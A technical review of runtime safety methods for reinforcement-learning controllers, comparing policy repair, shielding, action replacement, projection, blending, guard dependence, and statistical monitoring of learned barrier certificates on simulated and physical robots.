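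In three of the four tasks, the repair for the first obstacle took the longest. The first repair took 50 to 68 seconds in two tasks, 322 seconds in the mountain-car task and 932 seconds in the pendulum task. Of the 16 later obstacles, 15 needed only Stage I and took between 11 and 86 seconds, because the method could reuse the previous repair. When the box was 60% of its default size, every task failed, while larger boxes often needed the slower stages.

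### Local repair against shielding

Lv and colleagues argue that a shield suits obstacles that soon disappear, but is wasteful if it has to steer the machine around the same obstacle on every run. They compared shielding with policy repair over 200 runs. The times below cover three obstacles. The times for repair include the one-off repairs, and those for the shield include all its checks and interventions. The last column is calculated from these times and assumes that the shield adds the same amount of time to every run.

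| Task | Repair: time (s) | Shield: time (s) | Repair: reward | Shield: reward | Shield interventions | Runs until repair is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 95.7 | 573.2 | 54.59 | 51.30 | 1,354 | 33 |
| B2 | 115.4 | 158.6 | 94.70 | 93.05 | 389 | 146 |
| Mountain car | 379.3 | 1,010.0 | 93.55 | 92.73 | 2,360 | 75 |
| Pendulum | 1,101.5 | 1,841.0 | −175.92 | −199.5 | 5,789 | 120 |

Repair had a higher reward than the shield in every task, though the difference was small in two. All repair runs succeeded, compared with 97% of shield runs in B1 and 99% in B2. For a mining vehicle that drives the same route every day, even 146 runs may be a short time, but a delivery robot that passes a parked van only twice would do better with a shield. Lv and colleagues make the same distinction and do not consider repair better in general.

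Total computing time also doesn't show when the computing has to happen. A shield computes during every run, while a repair has to finish before the machine enters the affected area. The pendulum's first repair took more than 15 minutes, during which a real machine would have to stop, stay out of that area or rely on a shield. The comparison included only one shielding method, and a faster one would take more runs to exceed the repair's total computing time.

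The repair also assumes that the machine detects the obstacle correctly and that the model of its motion is accurate. Lv and colleagues suggest enlarging the obstacle to cover known errors, as engineers do for filters.

### Building the filter into the policy

Filters require especially heavy computation for teams of robots, because the number of pairs that could collide grows with the square of the team size. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) measured 16.9 milliseconds per step for a joint barrier filter with 20 robots and 0.6 milliseconds per robot for their policy. The filter would still fit into the 50 milliseconds between commands, but it needs the position and proposed action of every robot, whereas the policy uses only what each robot senses nearby.

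They therefore train with the filter and deploy without it. But when the filter was simply switched off after training, policies trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, collided in 98.3% of episodes. During training, the filter had turned their unsafe proposals into safe actions, so the critic learned to give those proposals high values. The filter had also kept the robots away from near-collisions, so the policies were never trained on them.

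The remedy has two parts. First, the policy learns only from the actions that the robots executed. Thananjeyan and colleagues instead recorded the proposed actions, which makes sense because their recovery policy stays in place after training. Second, Gadipudi and colleagues generate artificial near-collision states, run the filter on them, and train the policy to copy the filter's actions. This step, which they call distillation, needs no dangerous experiments because no robot has to enter those states.

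Copying is never perfect, so they calculate how much error the policy can afford. Let $\nu$ be the amount by which the barrier $h$ falls faster than the filter would allow. For robots that set their velocity directly, each time step $\Delta t$ satisfies

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)\,h(s_t) - \Delta t\,\nu,$$

where $\alpha$ is the slope in the barrier condition. If the robots start safely and $\nu$ never exceeds $\bar\nu$, then $h$ never falls below $-\bar\nu/\alpha$, however long they run. With $\alpha = 2$ per second and a safety margin of 0.1 m, for example, the policy could break the condition by almost 0.2 m/s at every step without causing a collision.

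Training measures only the average error over the states that the engineers chose, so it does not establish such a limit for every state. Gadipudi and colleagues can turn that average into a bound on the probability of a collision only if the chosen states cover those that the robots later encounter. The bound does not apply to robots with inertia, for which the researchers rely on tests.

In those tests, the policies with local sensing had no collisions in 1,800 episodes across six settings. CBF-RL, an earlier method that trains with a filter and penalises unsafe proposals, collided in up to 44% of episodes with the same sensing. Policies that received the whole scene as input collided in up to 8.3% of episodes.

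The next table shows what each part of the training contributed for robots with inertia. All policies were trained with three robots, and the last two columns show their results with 16.

| Training | Collisions, 3 robots (%) | Goals reached, 3 robots (%) | Collisions, 16 robots (%) | Goals reached, 16 robots (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executed actions and distillation | 0.0 | 93.4 | 7.0 | 99.6 |
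| Distillation only | 0.0 | 93.2 | 2.0 | 92.6 |
| Executed actions only | 8.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| SAC and distillation | 0.0 | 95.4 | 13.0 | 99.6 |
| SAC only | 98.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 |

Distillation provides most of the safety. Adding reinforcement learning helps more robots in the larger team reach their goals but also causes more collisions. In a separate test, after training with fewer obstacles, teams of up to eight robots had no collisions. With 20 robots in random layouts, 3.3% of episodes had a collision. Gadipudi and colleagues also flew teams of three and five small quadrotors without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without contact, although a motion-capture system supplied their positions.

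### Access to the controller

Policy repair usually requires access to the controller's weights, whereas a filter can guard a controller without it. Zhou and colleagues need to fine-tune the policy's weights, but they don't need its original training data. Yu and colleagues retrain both the policy and the certificate. Distillation requires even more access, because it shapes the policy during its original training.

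ReachECO comes closest to avoiding this problem, since its patch leaves the original circuit intact and only adds to its output. The verifier still needs the boundaries of every cell and the action inside it. An engineer who buys a controller therefore needs the supplier to provide these details or carry out the repair.

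## What the comparisons of replacement, projection and masking show

An engineer who cannot change the policy has to decide what the machine should do instead of an unsafe action. Replacement, projection and masking all keep the system safe if the model of the system is right. They differ in how well the controller does its task, how often the safety component acts and how sensitive they are to small errors in the model. Published comparisons mostly measure the first two, and mostly for policies trained with the safety component already running.

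### One safe set for all three corrections

Krasowski and colleagues were the first to compare all three corrections experimentally. They used two balancing tasks. The first is an inverted pendulum with two state variables and one action. The second is a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane, with six state variables, two actions and random disturbances within known limits. For each task, they computed one set of states from which a safe action always exists and used it for all three corrections.

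The experiments used five algorithms to train controllers, with ten random seeds for each. Two were versions of PPO, one for continuous actions and one for a finite set of actions. The others were SAC, deep Q-learning (DQN) and TD3, which is also for continuous actions. In the main comparison, replacement meant drawing a random action from the safe set.

No guarded controller violated the specification. In the quadrotor task, the unguarded controllers from continuous PPO, TD3 and SAC still had violation rates of 94% to 96% after training. Replacement earned the highest reward on average and intervened least. The methods differed little in the pendulum task, because most of the trained controllers balanced the pendulum without any interventions.

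The table shows the quadrotor results after training for four of the algorithms. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Algorithm | Replacement: reward | Replacement: interventions (%) | Projection: reward | Projection: interventions (%) | Masking: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | 23 | −0.31 | 47 | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | 2 | −0.34 | 46 | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19 | 12 | −0.25 | 26 | −0.16 |
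| DQN | −0.05 | 0 | −0.09 | 12 | −0.15 |

With SAC, replacement scored −0.15 and intervened in 5% of steps, while projection scored −0.20 and intervened in 52%. Replacement beat projection with four of the five algorithms, but projection did better with continuous PPO, and masking was best with TD3. Each figure comes from only 30 test episodes, and the standard deviations reach 0.16, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Discrete PPO did not need a guard by the end of training, when its unguarded controller had no violations and a reward of −0.11.

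The kind of replacement matters as much as the choice between replacement and projection. Krasowski and colleagues also tested replacing unsafe actions with those of a failsafe controller. Averaged over the five algorithms, random replacement scored −0.18, the failsafe controller −0.23 and projection −0.24. Most of replacement's advantage over projection in the headline result thus comes from drawing safe actions at random, which few engineers would want a deployed car to do. However, they cite work by Ceusters and others on energy management in which a failsafe controller performed better than random safe actions.

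### Why the corrections affect learning

A correction changes which actions the learner tries. Early in training, the controller of the cart from the first section might choose accelerations evenly between −2 and 2 m/s². At the starting position, only the 18% of that range between −2 and about −1.295 m/s² is safe. Projection changes the other 82% of choices to −1.295, and a failsafe controller changes them to −2. Random replacement spreads them over the whole safe range, so the learner tries more of the safe actions.

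Masking should have little effect on exploration, because the policy chooses directly among safe actions. But for continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues had to invent a simple version, which shrinks the full range of actions to fit inside the safe range. This version requires both ranges to have the same centre, a restriction that does not apply to masking a finite set of actions. The cart's range is centred on zero acceleration, which is unsafe at the start, so this version could not protect the cart. The mixed results for continuous masking may reflect the same-centre requirement more than a weakness in masking itself.

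Corrections also hide the consequences of unsafe proposals. Whether the cart's controller proposes +1 or −1 m/s², projection executes −1.295 m/s², so both proposals earn the same reward. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this many-to-one mapping makes it hard for a critic to learn how actions differ in value. Replacement has the same weakness, but its substitute is usually further from the policy's proposal. Unsafe proposals then tend to earn less reward, which discourages the policy from making them. This could explain why replacement intervened much less often than projection, although the benchmark did not test the explanation.

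### What the learner records

For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues compared recording the proposed action with recording the executed one, and also tried adding a penalty for each correction. The penalty worked best on average. With discrete PPO and projection, it cut interventions from 46% to 2% of steps and improved the reward from −0.34 to −0.24. With SAC and projection, interventions fell only from 52% to 49%. The penalty also brought the average rewards of the correction methods closer together, to −0.16 for random replacement, −0.19 for the failsafe controller and −0.21 for projection.

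Whether to record the executed action or the proposed one for training depends on the algorithm. PPO is on-policy, so it assumes that its training data come from the current policy. An executed action that the policy would hardly ever choose breaks this assumption. In the pendulum task, continuous PPO with projection scored −0.06 and needed no interventions when it learned from its own proposals. When it learned from the executed actions, it scored −1.14 and needed interventions in 76% of steps. TD3, SAC and DQN are off-policy, so they can learn from actions that another controller chose. With projection in the quadrotor task, recording the executed action slightly improved the reward for all three.

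This helps reconcile the earlier sections' conflicting advice about which action to record, but the right choice also depends on whether the safety component will stay in place.

### What the benchmark leaves open

Krasowski and colleagues expect their results to carry over to real systems, because engineers often verify a complex machine using a simpler model plus a disturbance term. That argument supports the safety guarantee more than the ranking of the methods. Both tasks consist of holding a system near a resting point, and the method of representing the safe set requires too much computation for systems with many state variables. The model was also correct by design. Under these conditions, projection's lack of a safety margin does no harm, while a failsafe controller's extra caution only lowers the reward.

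The reasons for replacement's success largely disappear once a policy is finished, because it no longer needs to explore and a penalty can no longer teach it to propose safer actions. A random safe action may take the machine into states that the policy has never encountered, while projection chooses the safe action closest to the one the policy proposed. Projection could therefore outperform replacement on a finished policy, although replacement could again do better if the model is inaccurate. Krasowski and colleagues cite an argument by Fisac and others that, in uncertain real environments, moving as far as possible from danger performs better than projection.

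The best evidence on fixed policies comes from Kim and colleagues. In their driving simulations, handover to a backup did better than a barrier-based projection, but the scenarios suited one of the filters. The simulations did not test masking.

### Blending the policy with a backup

Cao and colleagues object to abrupt corrections of any kind. Their method, AutoSafe, executes a weighted average of the policy's action and a backup controller's action:

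$$a^{\text{exec}} = (1-\lambda)\,a + \lambda\,a^{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-m)}-1}{e^{p}-1}.$$

Here $m$ is the safety margin, scaled to be 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its edge. The policy learns the sharpness $p$ along with the task. Halfway to the edge, the backup has a weight of 38% if $p = 1$ and almost 0% if $p = 25$. At the edge, the backup fully replaces the policy's action, and this replacement provides the safety guarantee. Blending before that point makes the transition gradual but doesn't guarantee safety, because an average of a safe and an unsafe action can be unsafe.

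The experiments covered a cart that balances a pole, insulin control, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. All methods used SAC for training. The table gives the average return and the average number of violations over five seeds. Replacement uses the same backup controller as AutoSafe. Constrained learning discourages violations during training but doesn't block them.

| Method | Cart-pole | Insulin | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
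|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety component | 478.6 / 74 | −155.0 / 24 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 601.5 / 1,896 |
| Replacement | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,880.5 / 0.2 |
| Projection | 448.2 / 44 | −143.4 / 13 | 132.4 / 877 | 12.9 / 17,502 |
| Constrained learning | 474.9 / 99 | −192.6 / 24 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 17.9 / 17,825 |
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015.2 / 0 |

Projection does far worse than replacement in the table, but the two methods used different safe sets. Replacement used a region from which the backup controller could recover. Projection used the raw limits on the state, such as the distance between the cart and the end of its track. Like the distance to the wall in the earlier example, such a barrier puts no useful limit on the action, and Cao and colleagues report that the optimiser often found no solution near the edge. They also acknowledge that more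 tuning might have helped. The results are therefore evidence against using a badly chosen barrier, and we can infer little from them about projection with a valid one.

The comparison between AutoSafe and replacement is fairer. AutoSafe's clearest advantage was in the quadrotor task, where replacement earned almost no reward at most settings tried. In the insulin task, replacement did slightly better. For the four-legged robot, which method did better depended on how early the backup took over. When it took over earlier, neither method had any violations, but replacement earned a reward of 1,970 and AutoSafe 1,479.

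In a further cart-pole test, abrupt replacement disrupted learning when the backup steered towards a different point from the task's target. The backup always steered towards the centre of the track, and the target was 0, 0.1 or 0.2 m from it. With the two more distant targets, the intervention rate under replacement stopped falling after about 20,000 steps and the critic's error rose sharply, while AutoSafe continued to reduce its reliance on the backup. The disruption affects policies that are still learning with a guard in place, so it is no reason to prefer blending for a policy that has finished training.

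Computing time does matter after deployment. Projection took 8.0 to 8.9 milliseconds per step, compared with 0.3 to 2.9 for replacement and 2.8 to 4.3 for AutoSafe. All three are fast enough for a loop that runs 50 times a second, but this version of projection would be too slow for the four-legged robot, whose loop runs 200 times a second and leaves only 5 milliseconds per step.

### When a policy comes to depend on its guard

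A policy that trains with a guard may never learn to act safely without it. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to find out how often this happens. "Run time assurance" is their term for a component that monitors and corrects actions. They used PPO and SAC on a pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft docking task, with ten seeds for each combination. After training, they tested every agent 100 times with the guard on and 100 times with it off.

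The next table shows how often PPO agents docked successfully when trained with a guard that replaced unsafe actions with a backup controller's. The guard either used a safe set defined in advance or simulated the backup controller at each step to check whether it would still work.

| Task | Safety check | Penalty for interventions | Docked, guard on (%) | Docked, guard off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
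| 2D | simulated backup | no | 92 | 34 |
| 2D | simulated backup | yes | 73 | 46 |
| 3D | simulated backup | no | 50 | 44 |
| 3D | simulated backup | yes | 89 | 92 |
| 2D | set defined in advance | no | 85 | 83 |
| 2D | set defined in advance | yes | 88 | 89 |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that the random seed partly determines which ones do. A penalty makes dependence less likely but does not always prevent it, as the second row shows.

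Success rates can also fail to show that agents depend on the guard. In the fifth row, turning off the guard hardly changed the docking rate, but the agents then broke a speed limit in 155 of the 230 steps in an average run. The agents in the last row, which had trained with a penalty, did so in about one step per run. Any test for dependence should therefore count violations as well as successes.

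Learning from the executed actions was the riskiest choice for PPO. In the pendulum task, agents trained this way kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps with the guard on, but for an average of 65 steps with it off. This matches the poor results for the same combination in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark.

The ablation also favours replacement over projection for training. Hamilton and colleagues attribute this to the backup intervening late, which leaves the agent more freedom to explore. Agents trained with projection docked successfully earlier in training but needed more samples to reach a high return. Some of the best agents had trained with no guard and a penalty for each violation, which is an option only if crashes during training are harmless. The SAC agents almost never docked in the 2D task with a predefined safe set, whatever their guard, so those runs cannot show whether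 SAC agents depend on a guard to complete the task.

Later work has found much stronger dependence on the filter. In multi-robot tests by Gadipudi and colleagues, SAC policies collided in nearly every episode without it. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes a policy that also chooses how long to wait before its next command. Its experiment disabled the safety override and its penalty together. Control became worse in the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks, but the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

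Some researchers accept that the policy will depend on the filter. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns of this dependence but treats it as harmless if the filter stays on, and the optimality result in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* assumes the same filter in training and use. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) aims for a policy that works with the filter and learns to avoid unnecessary overrides. Accepting dependence is reasonable if the filter is reliable, but it makes the filter part of the controller, so an engineer who later replaces it with a stricter one, or switches from projection to full braking, has to test the combination again.

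### Trials on real machines

Of the 47 provably safe methods that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, only about six had undergone physical experiments, two each for aerial vehicles, driving and robot arms. They describe real-world applications as limited and call for faster verification and common benchmarks.

Cao and colleagues tested AutoSafe on a real cart-pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, ran the policy and its safety component at 50 commands a second, while a separate workstation updated the network. In three training runs, the system interacted safely, its performance improved and the weight of the backup fell. The trial shows that the method can run on modest hardware, but not that it is better there than replacement or projection, because Cao and colleagues did not run either on the same machine. The millisecond timings above come from the simulated tasks.

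The physical tests of Recovery RL and FAITH were too small to fill this gap, and Gadipudi and colleagues' quadrotors flew without a filter.

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) comes closer to the deployed case, although its policies were trained by imitation. It tests one learned filter on a weak policy and a strong one without retraining either. The strong policy had one violation with the filter and one without it, each a spilled sweet, and the filter made no unnecessary overrides. This suggests that a filter can avoid interfering with a good policy, but there were too few violations to show whether it makes that policy safer.

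### An experiment for finished policies

A fair test would use policies that have never trained with a guard and would keep their weights fixed. Every correction would use the same model and the same safe set, unlike in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. The test should include a failsafe controller, a random safe action, projection onto the edge of the safe set and projection with a margin. It can include masking only if the policy's ranking of the remaining actions is available, which is not the case for a black-box controller that outputs one action.

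Comparisons should also test each correction from the same starting states and under the same disturbances. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) used such paired tests to evaluate a filter with an exact simulator, added to already trained robot policies that act on images and instructions. In one set of 500 pairs, the filter made 122 unsafe episodes safe but also made seven safe episodes unsafe, which an overall safety rate would not have shown.

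With a correct model, all the corrections should prevent violations, so the experiment would compare task return, intervention rate and the slowest response time. It would then have to introduce controlled model errors, such as weaker brakes, delayed commands or noisy sensors. Only these tests can show whether projection's better performance justifies its smaller safety margin.

Comparing low failure rates on a real machine takes many runs. Suppose that one correction fails in 1% of runs and another in 0.5%. If the runs are independent, a standard test needs about 4,700 runs of each correction to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Few laboratories could do that with a real aircraft or car. It would be more practical to measure delays and model errors on the machine, use them in a large simulated comparison, and then return to the machine to check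 the simulation's predictions of intervention rates and stopping distances.

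## Whether detection and repair should be separate

Wang and colleagues divide runtime safety into detecting unsafe actions and repairing them, and present MORTAR as a method that connects the two. For earlier work on detection, they cite a 2022 review by Gu and others and SMARLA, the monitor by Zolfagharian and colleagues. For repair, they cite a 2020 paper by Zhou and others, the safety critic of Bharadhwaj and colleagues, and the shields that Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Shield Synthesis*.

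These works are hard to sort into detection and repair. Gu and others review safe reinforcement learning as a whole. Bharadhwaj and colleagues' critic flags a risky action and also ranks the substitutes. Bloem and colleagues' shields monitor a controller's inputs and outputs and correct a wrong output within the same time step. SMARLA is the clearest example of detection alone, because it leaves the response to a driver or emergency brakes.

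Gao and colleagues describe a safety filter as a monitor plus an intervention mechanism. In the AutoSafe article, Cao and colleagues list three parts: a monitor, a fallback policy, and a mechanism that determines when and how the fallback acts. They say researchers have paid little attention to the third part. Most methods both detect and repair unsafe actions, so the practical dispute is whether detection and repair should rely on the same model.

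| Method | What raises the verdict | What answers it | Shared model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield from a safety game | Winning region computed from a model | An action that stays in the region | Yes |
| Barrier filter | Barrier condition | Nearest action that meets it | Yes |
| Safety layer | Linear prediction of a safety signal | Formula using the same prediction | Yes |
| Model predictive shielding, gatekeeper | Simulation of the policy, then the backup | Backup controller | Partly |
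| SMARLA | Random forest on Q-values | Driver or emergency brakes | No |
| Conservative safety critic | Critic | New draws from the policy, ranked by the critic | Yes |
| Recovery RL | Critic | Recovery policy trained with the critic | Yes |
| FAITH | Critic | Filter network trained against the critic | Yes |
| Receding-horizon critic of Ju and colleagues | Five networks | Step along the critic's gradient | Yes |
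| MORTAR | Predicted robustness | Steps along its gradient | Yes |
| Certificate repair | Conditions on a learned barrier | Retraining of policy and barrier | Yes |
| ReachECO | Verifier's reachable sets | New actions that the verifier checks | Yes |

SMARLA is the only entry marked "no" in the table, and it does not repair actions itself. Sharing a model between detection and repair can cause problems even when the model is not a neural network. For example, the filter on the cart with worn brakes used the same wrong value for braking power to check actions and to correct them.

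### The case for separation

One argument for separation is that a component should not check its own work. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks on robots controlled by large language and vision models, and describes defences in which one component proposes a behaviour and another authorises it. Liu, Guo and colleagues warn that the authorising component may add little protection if it uses the same model, similar prompts or the same estimate of the robot's surroundings. They therefore want benchmarks to record how independent a defence is. The same problem can arise without an attack, because two components can share an ordinary training error.

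Separation also lets engineers change one part and keep the other. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters, using a simulation in which a robot arm carries a conductive object past a battery. An episode counts as hazardous if the object comes within 20 mm of both terminals at once, because it could then short-circuit the battery. They kept the policy, a version of OpenVLA, fixed throughout.

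They tried several detectors that each predict the object's position over the next three steps. One rejects an action if the object would come within 20 mm of both terminals, and another if it would come within 10 mm of either. They combined each detector with each of four responses: holding the arm still, retreating from the terminals, making an approximate projection, or taking the first acceptable action from a list ordered by closeness to the policy's command. The table gives results for 192 episodes per combination.

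| Response | Both terminals: hazard (%) | Both terminals: task done (%) | Either terminal: hazard (%) | Either terminal: task done (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 26.9 | 44.8 | 26.9 | 44.8 |
| Hold still | 3.6 | 14.6 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Retreat | 1.6 | 42.7 | 1.6 | 44.3 |
| Projection | 14.1 | 46.9 | 15.6 | 45.3 |
| Ordered list | 21.9 | 50.0 | 35.9 | 51.6 |

Both detectors gave the same hazard rate when the response was retreat, but with the same detector, the rate varied from 1.6% to 21.9% depending on the response. One combination of detector and response left more hazardous episodes than using no filter. Cao, Song and colleagues explain that small corrections keep the object near the terminals, where it can easily become hazardous again.

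The scoring partly explains the results in the last two columns. An object 15 mm from both terminals satisfies the 10 mm rule but still counts as a hazard. But the first detector has no such mismatch, and the order of the responses is the same.

Another argument is that if an alarm means the detector's information has become unreliable, a repair based on that information may be unreliable too. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) considers a robot whose state estimate fails in unfamiliar conditions. After the alarm, the robot switches to a fallback policy that uses only measurements that are still reliable. An aircraft might land, for example, because it can stay on the ground without knowing its exact position.

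The fallback still has to be available when the detector raises an alarm, so the method restricts normal operation to states from which the fallback can work. The detector and the fallback use different information, but engineers have to design them together.

### The case for one model

Wang and colleagues argue that using one model for detection and repair keeps the two consistent, because the repair improves the same score that triggered the alarm. A separate repair method might improve something else, such as the smoothness of the robot's movement, without moving the robot away from the hazard.

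The battery experiment also supports this argument. Its most successful response, retreat, used the detector's own measure of clearance to choose the direction that increased clearance the most. However, it had the advantage of exact distances from the simulator, whereas a learned score contains errors.

The right time for an alarm also depends on the repair. Bloem and colleagues build their violation monitor to find the last moment at which the shield can still prevent a violation. A detector designed without a particular response in mind cannot calculate that moment. SMARLA's short highway warnings, for example, might leave enough time for automatic brakes but not for a human driver.

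A correction can also affect which states the monitor should continue from. Bloem and colleagues give the example of traffic lights at a crossing, where the two roads must never both have a green light and the green light may change roads only after both lights have been red. Suppose the farm road has a green light and the controller requests green for both roads. The shield can leave only the farm road green or turn both lights red. A monitor that followed only the controller's request would have no legal state to continue from. The shield's monitor therefore tracks every state the controller could have reached with a legal request and uses later outputs to narrow these down.

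Ju and colleagues compared two versions of their safety critic. One evaluated only states and relied on a separate model of the robot's dynamics to predict the effect of an action. The other evaluated the state and action together. The combined version did better under disturbances and changed conditions because errors in the separate dynamics model led to wrong corrections.

### When a search finds the detector's mistakes

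The main danger of a shared model is that a search for a better score can find errors in the model instead of safer actions. Suppose the predicted score is

$$M(s,a) = R(s,a) + e(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the true score and $e$ is the model's error. A search that increases $M$ favours actions with a high $R$, but also actions for which $e$ is high. If the same model then approves the result, nothing distinguishes the two cases.

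For example, suppose every available action has a true score of −0.1, and an action needs a predicted score of at least 0 to pass. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A single action then has a 16% chance of passing, and a search that tries ten actions has an 82% chance of finding at least one that passes.

A second model with independent errors of the same size would reduce the chance of executing a wrongly approved action to 13%. If the search instead went through the ten actions until both models approved one, the chance would be 22.5%, because the search would then select for errors in both models. If the second model made the same errors as the first, the chance would remain at 82%. Errors for similar actions are correlated in practice, so real figures would differ.

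This is a natural concern for MORTAR because its search method was designed to fool neural networks. *SPAR* (2026), which concerns policies trained on recorded data, describes the same problem for critics that estimate reward. It argues that following such a critic's gradient can amount to generating adversarial examples for the critic, and it uses sampling instead. This supports the mechanism but does not measure how often it happens with safety scores.

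Wang and colleagues provide indirect and mixed evidence. They ran two standard search methods, Nelder-Mead and COBYLA, with limits of 3 and 100 iterations. If the longer searches mainly exploited errors, they should usually have done worse. The longer search had a higher success rate in 13 of 32 comparisons, a lower one in 8 and the same rate in 11.

The peg-in-hole task with PPO is still the clearest warning, because the long Nelder-Mead search did worse there than no repair. Even the short Nelder-Mead search cut the success rate by 8 percentage points, and both COBYLA searches reduced it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends heavily on the prediction model in both tasks and name missed violations as a priority for future work.

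A check by a second model could test the explanation directly. Researchers would train the second model on different runs, keep it out of the search, and use it to score repaired and unrepaired actions that the first model rates equally. Lower scores for the repaired actions would suggest that the search exploits the first model's errors. They would then replay the actions in a simulator from the same states. If the actions that only the second model rejects did not lead to more violations, the check would mainly be adding false alarms.

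A separately trained second network is not necessarily independent of the first. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) relies on separately initialised critics giving different values for unvisited states, and takes the lower value to avoid overestimates. But critics trained on the same data can share its gaps, and they can also share a bias from the training rule. Zhang and colleagues note that the discount factor in FAITH's training can shift the critic's target away from the true safety value, so a second critic with the same discount would have the same target.

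In the battery experiment, Cao, Song and colleagues added independent errors with a standard deviation of 20 mm to the measured clearances of the two terminals. The hazard rate with the either-terminal detector and retreat rose from 1.6% to 9.4%. An error half as large in the estimated size of the carried object raised the rate from 1.6% to 12.0%. The smaller error did more harm because it was shared, shifting both clearances in the same direction.

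A safety margin is an alternative to a second model. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) proves that if a critic's error never exceeds $\varepsilon$, tightening the safety threshold by $\varepsilon$ prevents optimistic errors from admitting an unsafe action. This holds even for actions found by a search, because the bound covers every action. However, a valid bound is hard to find for a neural network, and the experiments in *Safe Score Matching* used no margin.

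It may be best to use the first model's gradient to find an action and an independent check to approve it. The component then also needs a trusted response, such as full braking for the cart, to use if the check rejects the repair.

### Monitoring whether a learned barrier still holds

In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) separate the detector from the response and measure what the alarm achieves. Their detector monitors a learned barrier $B$ for a system with random disturbances. $B$ is higher in more dangerous states, is never negative, and is at least 1 outside the safe set. Its expected value must not rise from one step to the next. If these conditions hold, the probability of ever leaving the safe set when starting from $s_0$ is at most $B(s_0)$.

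The last condition may fail because training covered too few states or because the system has changed. The monitor tests it by observing each change $\delta_{t+1} = B(s_{t+1}) - B(s_t)$ and updating a score that starts at $M_0 = 1$:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,(1 + \lambda_t\,\delta_{t+1}).$$

The score $M_t$ works like a gambler's capital. The stake $\lambda_t$ is a bet that $B$ will rise, and it may depend only on past observations. If the barrier condition holds, the bets are not favourable on average. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the capital ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the monitor raises an alarm when $M_t$ reaches 20. The guarantee is "anytime-valid" because it holds however often the monitor checks the score and whenever the run stops.

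The stake increases when recent changes have mostly been upwards and is zero when they have mostly been downwards. It never exceeds $1/B(s_t)$, so the capital cannot become negative. Suppose $B$ falls from 0.1 to 0.01 and then rises to 0.2. Betting the maximum at every step would only double the capital, because the gambler loses money during the fall. Betting the maximum only during the rise would multiply the capital by 20 and raise the alarm.

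Engineers can also vary the threshold over a run of at most $K$ steps:

$$M_t \ge \frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}.$$

When $a > 1$, an early alarm needs more evidence, and the false-alarm limit remains $\alpha$. When $a < 1$, an early alarm needs less evidence, but the limit rises to $\alpha\,a^{1-K}$. Both limits apply to a single run, so false alarms can still accumulate over many runs.

"False alarm" here means an alarm while the barrier condition still holds, which is narrower than its meaning in the rest of the field. An alarm in a run that stays safe counts as correct if the condition has failed. In tests with two valid barriers, $\alpha = 5\%$ and a constant threshold, the highest alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9%.

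### Three uses of an alarm

Cao, Wu and colleagues use an alarm as evidence that the barrier is no longer valid, as a signal to stop the system, and as a source of data for an update between runs. They tested these uses on two simulated oscillators and a robot arm.

The first oscillator had a valid barrier until a new disturbance made it invalid. The second had a learned controller and a barrier that was invalid from the start. The robot used π0.5 for three tasks. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. The researchers introduced six faults, such as rotating the robot's movement commands or pushing its hand with a constant force. Each oscillator result covers a million runs, and the robot results cover 180 runs with faults.

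| | No response (%) | Stop at the alarm (%) | After the update (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbed oscillator: alarms | 47.27 | 47.27 | 0.00 |
| Disturbed oscillator: unsafe runs | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Controlled oscillator: alarms | 46.69 | 46.69 | 0.00 |
| Controlled oscillator: unsafe runs | 42.88 | 22.69 | 0.04 |
| Robot: alarms | 76.11 | 76.11 | 18.33 |
| Robot: unsafe runs | 46.11 | 10.56 | 0.56 |
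| Robot: tasks completed | 6.67 | 5.56 | 56.11 |

In the disturbed oscillator, the monitor correctly detected that the barrier was invalid, but no run became unsafe. Stopping after those alarms would have interrupted nearly half of the runs without preventing any harm. In the controlled oscillator, stopping at the alarm prevented fewer than half of the unsafe runs, even though the alarm rate was close to the rate of unsafe runs. That result also assumes that the system stops instantly, because the simulation ended the run at the alarm, while a real moving system would need time to slow down.

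The update for this oscillator retrained the policy and the barrier together, so the drop from 22.69% to 0.04% shows the value of policy repair, but not how much of the reduction came from the monitor's data.

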